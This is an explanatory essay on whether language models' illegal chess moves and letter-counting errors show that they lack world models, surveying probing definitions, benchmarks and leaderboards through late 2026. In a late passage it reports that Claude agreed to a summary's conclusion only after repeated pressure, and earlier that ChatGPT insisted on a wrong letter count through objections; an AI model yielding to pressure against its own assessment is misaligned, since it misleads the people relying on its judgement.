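# Whether Failures at Chess and Letter-Counting Show That Language Models Lack World Models

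## The argument from failure and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on general-purpose models of this kind, trained on books, websites, computer code and other material. Researchers disagree about what the network learns. Some think it only mimics the surface of its training text. Others think that learning to predict well pushes it towards a world model, which is an internal representation of the state of some domain and of how that state changes. Two small failures have become important evidence in this dispute, illegal moves at chess and wrong counts of the letters in common words. Both tasks have undisputed answers that a schoolchild can check.

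People began making ChatGPT play chess soon after its release in late 2022, and The Spectator's *LLM chess* recounts the many blunders and illegal moves that resulted. An early essay on ChatGPT, *On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World*, prints one whole game. On move 8, Black retreats a bishop to a7. Ten moves later, Black plays "18...Be7", bishop to e7. This is illegal because bishops move diagonally and e7 is on the same row as a7, with two of Black's own pawns in between. Black's other bishop could not have made the move either, since it was on a light square and e7 is dark.

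The counting example dates from 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. In *Blueberry Hill*, Kieran Healy (2025) published an exchange in which ChatGPT said "blueberry" has three b's, rather than two, and kept to that answer through repeated objections. One of Healy's students also asked and got the right answer. The older test word was "strawberry", which has three r's. Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* (2025) reported that ChatGPT was still counting only two in December 2025.

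### The argument from illegal moves

In June 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, built an argument about language models in general on errors like the bishop's. In steps, it runs:

1. To play chess properly, a program needs a record of which piece stands on which square, and must update it after every move.
2. Language models have taken in enormous amounts of chess, and they can state the rules correctly.
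3. They make illegal moves all the same, above all once a game has left the well-known openings.
4. So they never formed a model of the board.
5. Chess, with its fixed and published rules, ought to be an easy case. Models that fail to form a world model there do not form one of anything.

Chess programs have kept a board record from the start. Alan Turing built the program he wrote in 1949 around one, and Stockfish, the leading chess engine, still has one, although it now uses a neural network to judge positions. Willison (2024) quotes a paper in which OpenAI confirms that GPT-4's training data included recorded chess games, all between players of at least good club strength. Marcus presumes the same of other models.

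Marcus's best example of the gap between reciting the rules and playing by them is a game, sent to him by a reader, in which ChatGPT jumped a queen over a knight after explaining correctly and in detail that a queen cannot do this. At Marcus's request, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tried o3, a newer OpenAI model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. o3 illegally moved a pawn that was shielding its own king from attack, and Acher reported forcing illegal moves from it after as few as four and six moves. Marcus attributes the pattern to memorization. A model can copy its way through an opening because only 20 positions are possible after White's first move, but by the middle of a game there are billions of possible positions, and the model no longer has examples to copy.

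Yossi Kreinin's *LLMs aren't world models* (2025) reached a similar verdict two months later. Kreinin, a programmer, deliberately played weak opening moves that a model would rarely have seen. The model replied sensibly until about move 10, then tried to move a knight that was not there. A new attempt in 2025 went wrong by move 9. Kreinin suggests that training leads to such failures because it rewards a model for predicting moves and commentary, and knowing where the pieces are would help with that "very marginally, if at all". In Kreinin's view, models do learn some things about the world, such as the concept of gender, but only by accident.

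That reason is open to doubt. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, relay a contrary argument from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that the most efficient way to predict a text is often to work out what produced it. Someone who has to continue the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 does better to notice that the numbers are primes than to memorise them. In chess, the moves depend on the position. If memorised games stop helping by the middle of the game, as Marcus holds, then a model needs the position to predict moves from there on. Whether the gain is large enough for a model to learn to track the position, when it also has to predict the rest of its training text, is an empirical question that neither argument settles.

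### What the model receives and what it computes

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, often words or parts of words, and represents each one as a number. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer carries information from earlier tokens to later ones and adds its result to the vectors. The vectors at each layer are the network's activations. The network uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token, which completes one forward pass. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

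A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps in a single forward pass to work out the board from a list of moves. Written reasoning loosens this limit because what the model writes becomes part of its input. If it first spells out a word or lists where the pieces stand, it can use that text in later passes. Willison describes a modest version for chess, in which the prompt has the model repeat all the earlier moves before it chooses the next.

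Chess reaches a model in one of three notations. This is the same position, the start of an opening called the Ruy Lopez, in each:

| Notation | What it writes down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PGN (Portable Game Notation) | the game, as a numbered list of moves | `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5` |
| UCI (Universal Chess Interface) | each move, as start and end square | `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5` |
| FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation) | the position itself, row by row | `r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 3 3` |

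In PGN, "Bb5" names the piece and its destination but not its starting square. UCI gives both squares but not the piece; the research group Epoch AI asks for answers to its chess puzzles in this form, for instance b1c3. FEN gives the position directly. Capitals are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and digits count empty squares, while the end of the line records whose turn it is, who may still castle and some move counters. To work out the position from PGN or UCI, a model has to follow the whole game, a task researchers call state tracking. A FEN prompt removes that task, so an illegal move after one must have a cause other than losing track of the position over a long game.

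### Three meanings of "world model"

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term "world model" has no precise definition. Millière and Buckner likewise find several meanings in use and no standard test for any of them. Much of the disagreement over chess comes from switching between three meanings.

Marcus defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date) internal representations" of a set of entities in some part of the world. He has in mind an explicit model, comparable to a database, a physics engine or the board array of a chess program, where a programmer can point to the entry for the square e4. Nobody can point to such an entry in a language model, and Marcus says this is by design. But if a world model must be a classical data structure of this kind, illegal moves are irrelevant, because a language model would lack a world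 model even if it played without error. Illegal moves are evidence only if anything that does the job of a board record counts as a world model. In that case, activations might be doing that job, and researchers would have to examine them to find out. Marcus argues in both ways in his essay, and he also grants one solid case of the looser kind, a network that learned the board game Othello from move records.

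Looking inside calls for a definition that an experiment can test, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", supply one. Applied to chess it goes as follows. Let *w* be a game in progress and α(*w*) the move record that the network receives. Let *f*₁ be the part of the network up to some layer, so that *f*₁(α(*w*)) are its activations there, and let φ(*w*) say which piece stands on each square. The network contains a model of the board if some simple function *g* recovers the board from the activations:

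*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*), at least to a good approximation.

In practice *g* is a probe, a small classifier researchers train to read a fact such as what stands on e4. It has to be simple, because a complex one could work out the board from the moves itself, so its success would show nothing about the network. Li and colleagues call the world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can recover the board directly from the input, and "emergent" only if none can recover it from the output.

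A probe can find information that the network never uses. In the second part of their survey, Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A sensitive enough instrument might decode the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent it. Marcus, in *Muddles about Models*, had made much the same objection to researchers who found traces of geography in a language model, arguing that correlations are not causal models. So Li and colleagues add a causal condition. Let *z* be the activations, *f*₂ the rest of the network and *h* some feature of its output, such as which moves it rates highly. The board model is causal if *h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = φ₂(*g*(*z*)) for some function φ₂, which means that the board in the activations determines that feature of the output. Researchers test this by intervention. For example, they change the activations so that the probe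 no longer finds a knight on f3, and check whether the network stops proposing moves for it. A state that passes both tests is a causal state representation. It is less than a full world model, since the definition covers the current state but not how moves change it.

The remaining meaning concerns only behaviour. A model has a coherent world model if its outputs treat equivalent situations alike and different ones differently, even in unfamiliar cases. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world* describes the standard example, a network that gave almost perfect driving directions for New York. Researchers reconstructed the street map its directions implied and found streets that do not exist. When they closed some real streets, its performance collapsed. Li and colleagues don't define world models by behaviour because, they argue,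 a big enough lookup table could predict every tic-tac-toe position without modelling the game. They also allow that a network could have a usable representation of the board and still rely partly on brittle rules of thumb.

Kreinin's evidence is behavioural. The model proposed a move for a knight that wasn't on the board, so it had lost track of the position. This is fair evidence against a coherent world model of chess. It doesn't show whether the activations held a causal state representation, perhaps a faulty one, and it adds nothing to what everybody already knew about explicit data structures.

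### Where an error can come from

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of such arguments. If a model has some capacity, it should do well on every kind of task for which that capacity is enough. It fails on one such kind, so we should be less confident that it has the capacity. This is an inference to the best explanation, and it works only if no equally good explanation of the failure leaves the capacity in place. Its conclusion, lowered confidence, is also much weaker than Marcus's "never". For chess and spelling, the fault could lie in four places.

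A model may fail because its input hides the information it needs. Grzankowski and colleagues explain the "strawberry" errors this way. The model receives a few multi-letter tokens and has no direct access to the letters, so they compare the failure to a limit of eyesight. This explanation is good, but people apply it too freely. According to the blogger minimaxir (2025), Healy also tried formattings of "blueberry" that break the word into single-character tokens, and the model still answered three. The explanation applies less well to chess, because a PGN record contains everything needed to reconstruct the position, however the tokeniser splits the record.

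Another possibility is that the network has the information but does not compute the state from it. This is the critics' diagnosis, and the example of the bishop on e7 suggests it, but it covers two different cases. The network may never have learned to update a board, or it may have learned a procedure that needs more steps than one forward pass allows. Written reasoning should help in the second case.

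A network can also compute a state that does not reach its answer. People do this too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most answer "two", though they know that the Ark was Noah's. The clearest case in a network comes from small models that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites work showing that such a model can already contain a general method for the sums while memorised answers still cause errors. Some of the "blueberry" transcripts look similar. In minimaxir's trials, one version of GPT-5 often first answered that the word has three b's, then spelled it out and corrected the count to two. But output alone cannot show whether the model had already computed the right count and failed to use it, or whether that computation was missing until it wrote out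 the letters.

Finally, the model may be imitating incorrect play. Training on text rewards predicting the likely continuation, whoever wrote it. Millière and Buckner note that a model prompted to write as a conspiracy theorist will produce falsehoods about birds that it would not produce as an ornithologist. Similarly, a prompt that reads like a casual game between beginners may lead the model to play like a beginner. This explains bad moves better than illegal ones, because published game records contain hardly any illegal moves.

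### Competence and performance

Linguists have distinguished performance from competence since Noam Chomsky's work of 1965. For machines, Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A nervous student can fail an exam on material she knows, and a student who gets a sum wrong in her head may get it right with pen and paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists comparable obstacles for a language model: the format of the prompt, the tokeniser, the length of the context, and limits on the form of the answer.

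Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers use the distinction only to discount models' successes. In one of their examples, a team found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

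*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes an early parallel in chess. ChatGPT was given the complete game record before every move and asked for the next move with no commentary. It then played legally for 30 moves, at about the level of a decent club player who cannot see the board. The sample game begins 1. e4 f5 2. Nh3 fxe4 3. Nf4, a sequence not found in opening manuals, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have copied it. The paper concludes that ChatGPT had "fully internalized the rules", but the demonstration is too weak to support this because it includes no count of failed attempts. It does show that the way the game is presented to the model can change the result, and that an illegal move in a chatty conversation is weak evidence of how the same model plays from a clean record.

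The distinction between competence and performance can be used to excuse any failure. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, quote the linguist Roni Katzir, who rejects it outright for these systems: "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". Kreinin argues that a person offered a million dollars will get the answer right, whereas a machine that exists only to answer questions should get zero marks like anyone else, because nervousness can't explain its mistakes. Millière and Buckner accept part of this. They write that a claim that something held performance back needs its own evidence, or it is merely a way of rescuing a theory, and that psychologists seldom provide such evidence even for people.

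Millière and Rathkopf's criterion gives the objection a reasonable answer. The suspected obstacle must actually lower performance, and it must be independent of the capacity under test. Hu and Levy's case meets the criterion. A model may rate "every child has studied" as more probable than "every child have studied" and yet do badly when prompted to say which sentence is better English, and judging sentences is a separate skill from grammar. Supplying a full PGN record also meets the criterion, since the model must still work out from it where the pieces are. Supplying a list of the legal moves does not, because it would make nearly any model play legally by doing the disputed part of the task for it. Written reasoning is an intermediate case. If a model plays legally only after writing out the board at each turn, a record of the board certainly exists in the text, but whether to credit the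 model with it depends on which meaning of "world model" is at stake.

Failures can still be evidence against a capacity. Grzankowski and colleagues begin with a tutor whose pupil does well on the tutor's own tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, and the tutor is right to reconsider the pupil's ability. They accept that a bad enough pattern of errors would count strongly against a capacity. Judging that pattern requires knowing how often the errors occur, in which positions, and whether they stop when the suspected obstacle is removed, and a single error such as the bishop on e7 doesn't provide that information.

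Marcus's last step, generalizing from chess to every subject, needs more support than the rest of his argument. He backs it with other errors, including ChatGPT calling an American actor British, a drawing of a puppy with five legs, and a chatbot that lost a lightly disguised game of tic-tac-toe and kept playing after it was over. Any of the four causes could explain each of these errors, and each would need its own diagnosis. Li and colleagues suspect that a general-purpose model can at most have local world models, which work for some subjects and are absent for others. If they are right, a failure at chess is evidence only about chess, and even a model that never made another illegal move would have to be tested separately on other subjects.

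## How deployed language models play chess

The o3 games that Marcus cited were part of a longer series. Acher's *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, reports that a sequence of just four moves led GPT-5 to make an illegal move. Earlier tests had also led GPT-3.5, GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and o3 to make illegal moves. All these models could break the rules almost at once, but because Acher was searching for a weak point, the results don't show how often they did so in ordinary games.

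Casual games from the spring of 2025 had mixed results. *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* describes a game in which o4-mini played "monstrously well" for 15 moves and then hallucinated. Its human opponent, who ranked above 90% of players on the chess site Lichess, was in the worse position when the game ended. Grok 3 lasted four moves in the same series, and o3 and o4-mini-high had played catastrophically in earlier games. That August, the Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where language models compete at games, opened with a three-day chess exhibition. The Spectator called the play "woeful", but most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

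### Two benchmarks and what they supplied

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, had more than 50 models each play 30 games as Black against an opponent that picks its moves at random. On its turn, a model could view the board, get a list of the legal moves, or make a move. It received no record of earlier moves. It lost if it gave three invalid replies to one request or used up ten rounds of conversation without moving.

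Models without special training in written reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average and lost 71.9% by failing to follow this procedure. Reasoning models won 45.4% on average and lost 24.4% in this way. The effort setting controls how much a model writes before it answers, and at medium effort o3 won all 30 of its games. Some of the weaker models followed the procedure well but rarely won. GPT-4o, for example, drew 90% of its games, which on average ran almost to the limit of 100 moves a side. Against a chess engine, o3 at low effort earned a rating of 758 on the chess.com scale, slightly above the average player on that site.

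Newer models soon passed that mark, and in September 2025 Saplin's *Can LLMs Play Chess?* reported that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player. The procedure also limits what failures can show about world models, because a malformed reply counts as a failure even if the model represents the position correctly. In early notes on the project, Saplin wondered whether the list of legal moves turns chess into an exercise in following instructions.

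Liu, He and colleagues (2026) collected over 800 games by 13 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *ChessArena*. Most of the models received a list of legal moves because they could not play effectively without one. No model beat Maia-1100, a neural network that was built to play like a human amateur and is rated about 1600 on Lichess. A few did worse than a player that moves at random, mainly because they forfeited games by giving unusable replies. Several made illegal moves at high rates even when they were given the legal ones. Losing track of the board can't explain those errors, since any move on the list would have been legal.

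The "blindfold" mode of *ChessArena* did test state tracking, because the model sees only the moves, spread over a long conversation, and has to work out the position. Liu and colleagues found that o3, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking still played competently, while other models did much worse. They also gave Qwen3-8B, a small model near the bottom of their table, further training on conversations about chess and games from the benchmark. It then outperformed all the other models that answer without extended reasoning, provided it had the list of legal moves. Its earlier poor play was therefore due in good part to its training data, and not only to its architecture.

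### Play in late 2026

A hobbyist's public leaderboard covers the newer models. On each turn a model receives the position both in FEN and as a text diagram, along with the moves so far and any reasoning it wrote earlier, but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move it gets one more try, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. The legal-move rate counts first attempts only. The ratings approximate those on Lichess, because the models play against chess programs whose Lichess ratings are known. These are some of the entries from mid-November 2026, with 95% confidence ranges:

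| Player | Rating | Range | Games | Legal-move rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium effort | 2037 | 1923 to 2152 | 60 | 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct (2023) | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
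| Maia-1100 (fixed) | 1628 | – | 537 | 100% |
| o3 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 | 99.2% |
| Random mover (fixed) | 400 | – | 2003 | 100% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −500 | −588 to −412 | 299 | 47.8% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to roughly 2130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, which is the level of a strong club player. That rating is based on only 13 games, so its lead over GPT-6 Astra could be luck. But the finding that no language model can match Maia-1100 is out of date. Fourteen entries, some of them the same model at different effort settings, have ranges entirely above Maia-1100's rating. The oldest of these models, Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November 2025, eight months before *ChessArena* appeared at a conference.

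The leaderboard's author expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness. Acher's four-move sequence exploits such a weakness. GPT-5 at medium effort has a legal-move rate of 100.0% over 22 games on the leaderboard, yet Acher could make GPT-5 play an illegal move on demand. The two results are compatible because the leaderboard gives the model the position, and because ordinary opponents don't look for that sequence.

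Even a small rate of illegal moves spoils many games. If a model plays a legal move with probability *p* each time, and its errors are independent, its chance of making 40 moves without an illegal one is *p*⁴⁰:

- at 90%, about 1.5%
- at 98%, about 45%
- at 99.8%, about 92%

So a model that makes a legal move 98 times in 100 will still break the rules in more than half its games, and someone who plays it once or twice may well conclude that it doesn't know how the pieces move. Real errors are not independent, and they probably cluster in strange positions and long games. If so, more games have no illegal moves than the formula predicts.

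A high legal-move rate also doesn't guarantee good chess. The random mover never breaks a rule, and GPT-5 has a rating of only 1085 despite a legal-move rate of 100.0%. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) measures move quality with 100 positions that appear in no other source. Each comes from a game that began with six random moves by each side and continued between chess programs of varying strength. Each position has a single best move, and Epoch excluded positions where that move simply took an undefended piece.

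Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. The best two, with US ratings of 2400 and 2035, both got 75%, and the others scored between 40% and 50%. When the benchmark appeared in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40%, but that figure predates most of the models at the top of the leaderboard. An outside audit in October 2026 found that several versions of Claude often ran out of their text allowance before submitting a move, which was scored as a wrong answer. Epoch's second version, released the same month, prompts the model for an immediate move when the allowance runs out. A model that fails these puzzles may still represent the position perfectly, since even the best two human players missed a quarter of theirs with the board in front of them.

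### The old model that outplayed its successors

The strangest result in the table is from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which plays legal moves 99.6% of the time. The chat model GPT-3.5-turbo does so only 47.8% of the time, and even GPT-4 does so far less often than the instruct model. OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in September 2023 as a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives and was not trained to hold a conversation.

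*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini 2023) describes how to get the model to play this way. The prompt imitates the top of a PGN file, with the names and ratings of two famous players, followed by the moves so far. The model then predicts the next piece of text, which is a move. Carlini, a casual player, lost to it and saw no illegal moves among several thousand.

*Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) tested four OpenAI models over 878 games. Against Stockfish at reduced strength, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct performed at a rating of about 1750. Only 0.3% of its 23,066 moves were illegal, but one was enough to spoil a game, so they affected 16% of its games. In 53 of the 70 affected games, the model wrote all or the start of "1-0", the notation for a win by White, instead of a move. It was nearly always playing Black and usually losing badly, so these were in effect resignations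 rather than chess errors. Others were promotions in which it left out the name of the new piece. Only eight were ordinary illegal moves. Three moved a piece that was shielding the model's own king, three jumped over another piece, one captured a pawn of the model's own colour, and one went to a square the piece could not reach.

GPT-4's errors were different in that almost all were chess moves that were illegal in the position. It gave an invalid response in 30 of its 94 games against Stockfish, and GPT-3.5-turbo did so in 28 of its 30 games.

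Acher suspected that training for chat was to blame. A year later, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight looked into this by telling a range of models to act as a grandmaster and choose the next move against a weak setting of Stockfish. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that only GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did well. According to a passage from Dynomight that a reader quotes under the report, the open models could choose only legal moves, while OpenAI's models had ten tries to give a legal move before the software moved at random for them. The open models therefore lost without breaking any rules, so knowing which moves were allowed was not GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's only advantage.

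*Rauno's Shortform* lists the explanations that Dynomight considered. Chat training might destroy an ability that large models otherwise have, or GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct might have been trained on more chess games. The networks' designs might also differ in some way that matters, or chess might make up too small a share of the other models' training data. The first explanation fits poorly with results from other companies' models, whose versions without chat training played about as badly as the chat versions. But a reply to Rauno points out that this comparison is flawed, because Dynomight gave the versions without chat training an instruction to follow, when they are built to continue a text.

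The ability probably came from the training data. OpenAI selected games by good players for GPT-4's training data, and in November 2024 Willison wrote that no other company's model had yet shown any talent for chess. Being a completion model is not enough, because Acher also tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI completion model, and it made an illegal move in 72 of 73 games.

The prompt matters as well. In Dynomight's second round of tests, which Willison summarises, GPT-4o played nearly as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct when it was given three examples of a game's moves followed by a good reply and had to repeat the whole game before adding its own move. Neither change gave the model the positions of the pieces. GPT-4o could therefore already use a game record to find reasonable moves, but this ability was hidden under the usual chat prompt. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, the chat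 format was an independent obstacle to performance.

Better prompts don't always close the gap between chat models and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. When researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the same games in different formats, its rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%. They then trained it further on good moves, separately for each format. It still did worse when the moves arrived as alternating chat messages than when they arrived in one block, and no version became as reliable as the instruct model. The experiment doesn't show whether chat training had damaged the ability itself or the chat format was still interfering with it.

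Acher found that changing the players and event in the PGN header had no clear effect on the legality or strength of the model's moves. Making the model's choices more random lowered its rating by about 200 points but produced only slightly more illegal moves.

### Why one model has several ratings

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a rating of 2037 or 2178 on the hobby leaderboard, depending on its effort setting. It had a rating of 1869 on the AI Chess Leaderboard, which Doroshenko (2026) covered in *AI Benchmark Digest* in April. Its rating on chessbench.ai is 1149, the highest on that benchmark.

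Part of the discrepancy comes from how ratings work. In the Elo system, a player with rating *R* who meets an opponent with rating *S* can expect to score

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *R*)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding 1,000 to everybody's rating would change no prediction. What fixes the scale is the choice of opponents with known ratings. The hobby leaderboard uses Lichess ratings for this and sets its random mover at 400. *LLM Chess* uses a program called Dragon, whose weakest setting corresponds to about 250 on chess.com. The notes to the LLM Chess leaderboard warn readers not to compare ratings across different pools of players. o3 illustrates the problem, with 758 at low effort in *LLM Chess* and 1334 on the hobby leaderboard.

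The tests also give models different information on each turn. *LLM Chess* provides the legal moves but not the earlier ones, while the hobby leaderboard provides the earlier moves but not the legal ones. The tests also have different rules for illegal moves, which affect the ratings because a forfeit counts as a loss.

The figures from chessbench.ai have circulated through *ChessBench* (2026), a summary posted at York University in Canada. The summary, written by Anthropic's model Claude, argues that leading models fail "to maintain an adequate internal model of the board". In *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026), jonathan, who posted the summary, recounts that Claude at first disputed this claim and agreed only after repeated pressure. The figures may be right, but Claude's agreement under pressure is not further evidence for this interpretation of them.

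The summary's main evidence is a score called coherence, which is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.810 and o3 scores 0.716. These scores may nearly agree with the hobby leaderboard, where the two models' legal-move rates are 99.5% and 99.2%. Over 40-move games, a rate of 99.5% gives a coherence of 0.995 × 0.995⁴⁰, or about 0.81, and a rate of 99.2% gives about 0.72. Coherence scores that suggest the models lose track of the board may therefore reflect roughly one illegal move in 200 for Gemini and one in 125 for o3. GPT-5.5 doesn't fit this pattern. Its rates of 97% to 98% on the hobby leaderboard imply a coherence below 0.45, but chessbench.ai gives it 0.890, so the choice of protocol must matter a great deal for that model.

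The summary calls another result decisive: a list of legal moves raised the legal-move rate of a version of Claude Opus from 8% to 73%. But Claude Opus models do far better than 8% on the hobby leaderboard without a list. Claude Opus 4, for example, plays legally 95.2% of the time with its written reasoning turned off. Something about the test that produced the 8%, such as the prompt or answer format, must have made legal play much harder. Even with the list, 27% of the moves were illegal. As in *ChessArena*, these must be failures to use the list or to answer in the required form, and some of the errors made without the list may also have been answers in the wrong form. The summary acknowledges that the improvement does not show that the model lacked a record of the board. The model might have had one and failed to work out the legal moves from it.

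### What a legal game implies

The high legal-move rates of late 2026 come from models that receive the position as a FEN string on every turn. These rates are good evidence that the models can apply the rules to a board they can read, including in the unfamiliar positions that come up in any long game. But the FEN string makes it unnecessary to track the state of the board, so neither the rates nor the remaining errors are good evidence of whether the models can do so. When Claude Fable 5.2 makes an illegal move, it may have misread the FEN, misapplied a rule or written down the wrong square.

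Playing from the moves alone is a better test of whether a model tracks the board, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is still the most informative case. Acher began 73 of its games with ten random moves, which takes a game out of the openings people write about, and the model made an illegal move in only two of them. Memorizing famous games cannot explain this. Rules of thumb might explain some of it, since a model can often find a legal move by recalling where a piece last landed and how that piece moves. Over a whole game, though, the rules must also cover captures, blocked lines and checks, and rules that handled all of these without error would contain as much information as the board. Six of the eight ordinary errors Acher found involved a shielding piece or a blocked line, where such rules would be likely to fail, but human beginners also make these mistakes while looking at the board.

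A test by Carlini seems to be evidence against a coherent world model. Carlini took positions from chess puzzles and used a program to construct a second game leading to each one, made up of legal but absurd moves. A player might give away a queen to a pawn for no reason, for example. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct solved half as many puzzles after the absurd games as after the original ones, although the boards were identical. A model with a coherent world model of chess should treat equivalent positions alike.

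Carlini offers two explanations. The strange moves may have corrupted the model's record of the board, or they may have led it to predict the moves of weak players. Some evidence supports the second. When Carlini's prompt had White play the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which the king moves out on move two, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct replied by bringing out its own king. If a system predicts what particular players will do next, its predictions can differ between two games that reach the same position, because the games are evidence of different players. A corrupted board record should produce more illegal moves, while imitation of weak players should mostly produce legal but bad ones. The puzzles can't separate the two explanations because they count both kinds of move as failures. Acher's random openings left legality almost intact, which favours imitation, though ten random moves are a milder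 disturbance than the games Carlini's program constructed.

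## Tests of whether a language model knows the position and the rules

Carlini's absurd games did not show whether GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had lost track of the board or was imitating weak players. A more direct test is to give a model the moves and ask where the pieces are. The correct answer doesn't depend on how well anyone plays, so imitating weak players would not explain a wrong one.

### Reconstructing the board

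In Aidan Cooper's PGN2FEN benchmark, from May 2025, a model receives the moves of a game and must write the exact FEN string of the final position. Wen, Tang and Anderson report in *ChessQA* (2025) that PGN2FEN exposes failures of both legality and reconstruction in long games.

Exact matching is strict. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, count 75 items in a full record of a position: the contents of the 64 squares, and 11 more for whose turn it is, castling, en passant captures and the move counters. A model that puts every piece on the right square but gets a counter wrong earns nothing. The obvious remedy is to count how many characters differ between the two strings, but this can mislead badly. Take a white king and rook against a lone black king, with White to move:

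`4k3/8/8/8/8/8/8/R3K3 w - - 0 1`

White has 15 legal moves, ten with the rook and five with the king. Changing one character, the capital R to a lowercase r, makes the rook Black's and puts White's king in check, leaving only Kd2, Ke2 and Kf2 legal. Writing the counters as `37 60` instead of `0 1` changes four characters but doesn't affect the legal moves.

In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) therefore compare positions by the moves they allow. They generate random sequences of four single moves that are legal in the position the model reported, and measure what share of them is also legal in the true position. A second score measures the share of sequences legal in the true position that are also legal in the reported one. The rook example shows why both are useful. If a model wrote r for R, all three moves that are legal in the reported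 position are also legal in the true one, so the first score is 1 for sequences of one move. But only three of the 15 moves that are legal in the true position are legal in the reported one, so the second score is 0.2.

Researchers cut 10,000 human games from Lichess to lengths between 5 and 50 moves and asked GPT-4o to turn each into a FEN string. On the first of the two scores, which counts a four-move sequence only if every move is legal, GPT-4o averaged about 0.6 after 5 moves and 0.015 after 50. These scores are lower than the share of single moves that are legal. If the chance of a legal move were the same at each step, 0.6 would correspond to about 88% per move and 0.015 to about 35%, so most of the moves available on the board after 50 moves would still be wrong. Character counts would not have shown some of this, since they agreed well with the new score over the whole sample but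 hardly at all in the longest games.

The decline does not necessarily support the critics, because small errors compound here as they do with illegal moves. A model that updates the board correctly 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake would have a perfect board after 50 moves by each side in only about 37% of games. Comparing random games with human games of the same length would be more informative. Rules of thumb learned from human games should fail sooner when the moves are random, while a general method should work about equally well on both. Walker and Lyons built such a test by cutting random games to the lengths of human ones, but they used it on small networks trained from scratch. Harang and colleagues used only human games.

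A wrong FEN string also doesn't show that the network has no representation of the board. To write one, GPT-4o has to go through the position row by row, count each run of empty squares and write its length as a digit. It could make a mistake in any of these steps even if its activations held the right piece for every square. Harang and colleagues treat a correct reconstruction as strong evidence of state tracking, but they don't treat a failed one as proof of its absence. They also warn that rewording the prompt or letting the model reason in writing first can change the result substantially.

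### Questions about the rules

*ChessQA*, a benchmark of 3,500 questions, also tests reconstruction. Wen and colleagues ran it on 15 models, some both with and without extended reasoning. Its "structural" category has 1,100 questions on 11 basic tasks. In some tasks, the model must read a FEN string and list the pieces, say whether a king is in check, or name the squares a piece attacks or protects. In others, it must list every legal move, or every move that gives check. In the remaining three, it is given a starting position and up to 15 single moves, and must write the resulting FEN.

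A model that relied on rough rules of thumb should do badly here, because an answer with one missing or extra move counts as wrong. In the Ruy Lopez position shown earlier, Black has 30 legal moves. A model that judged each of them correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, would produce the full list only about 55% of the time.

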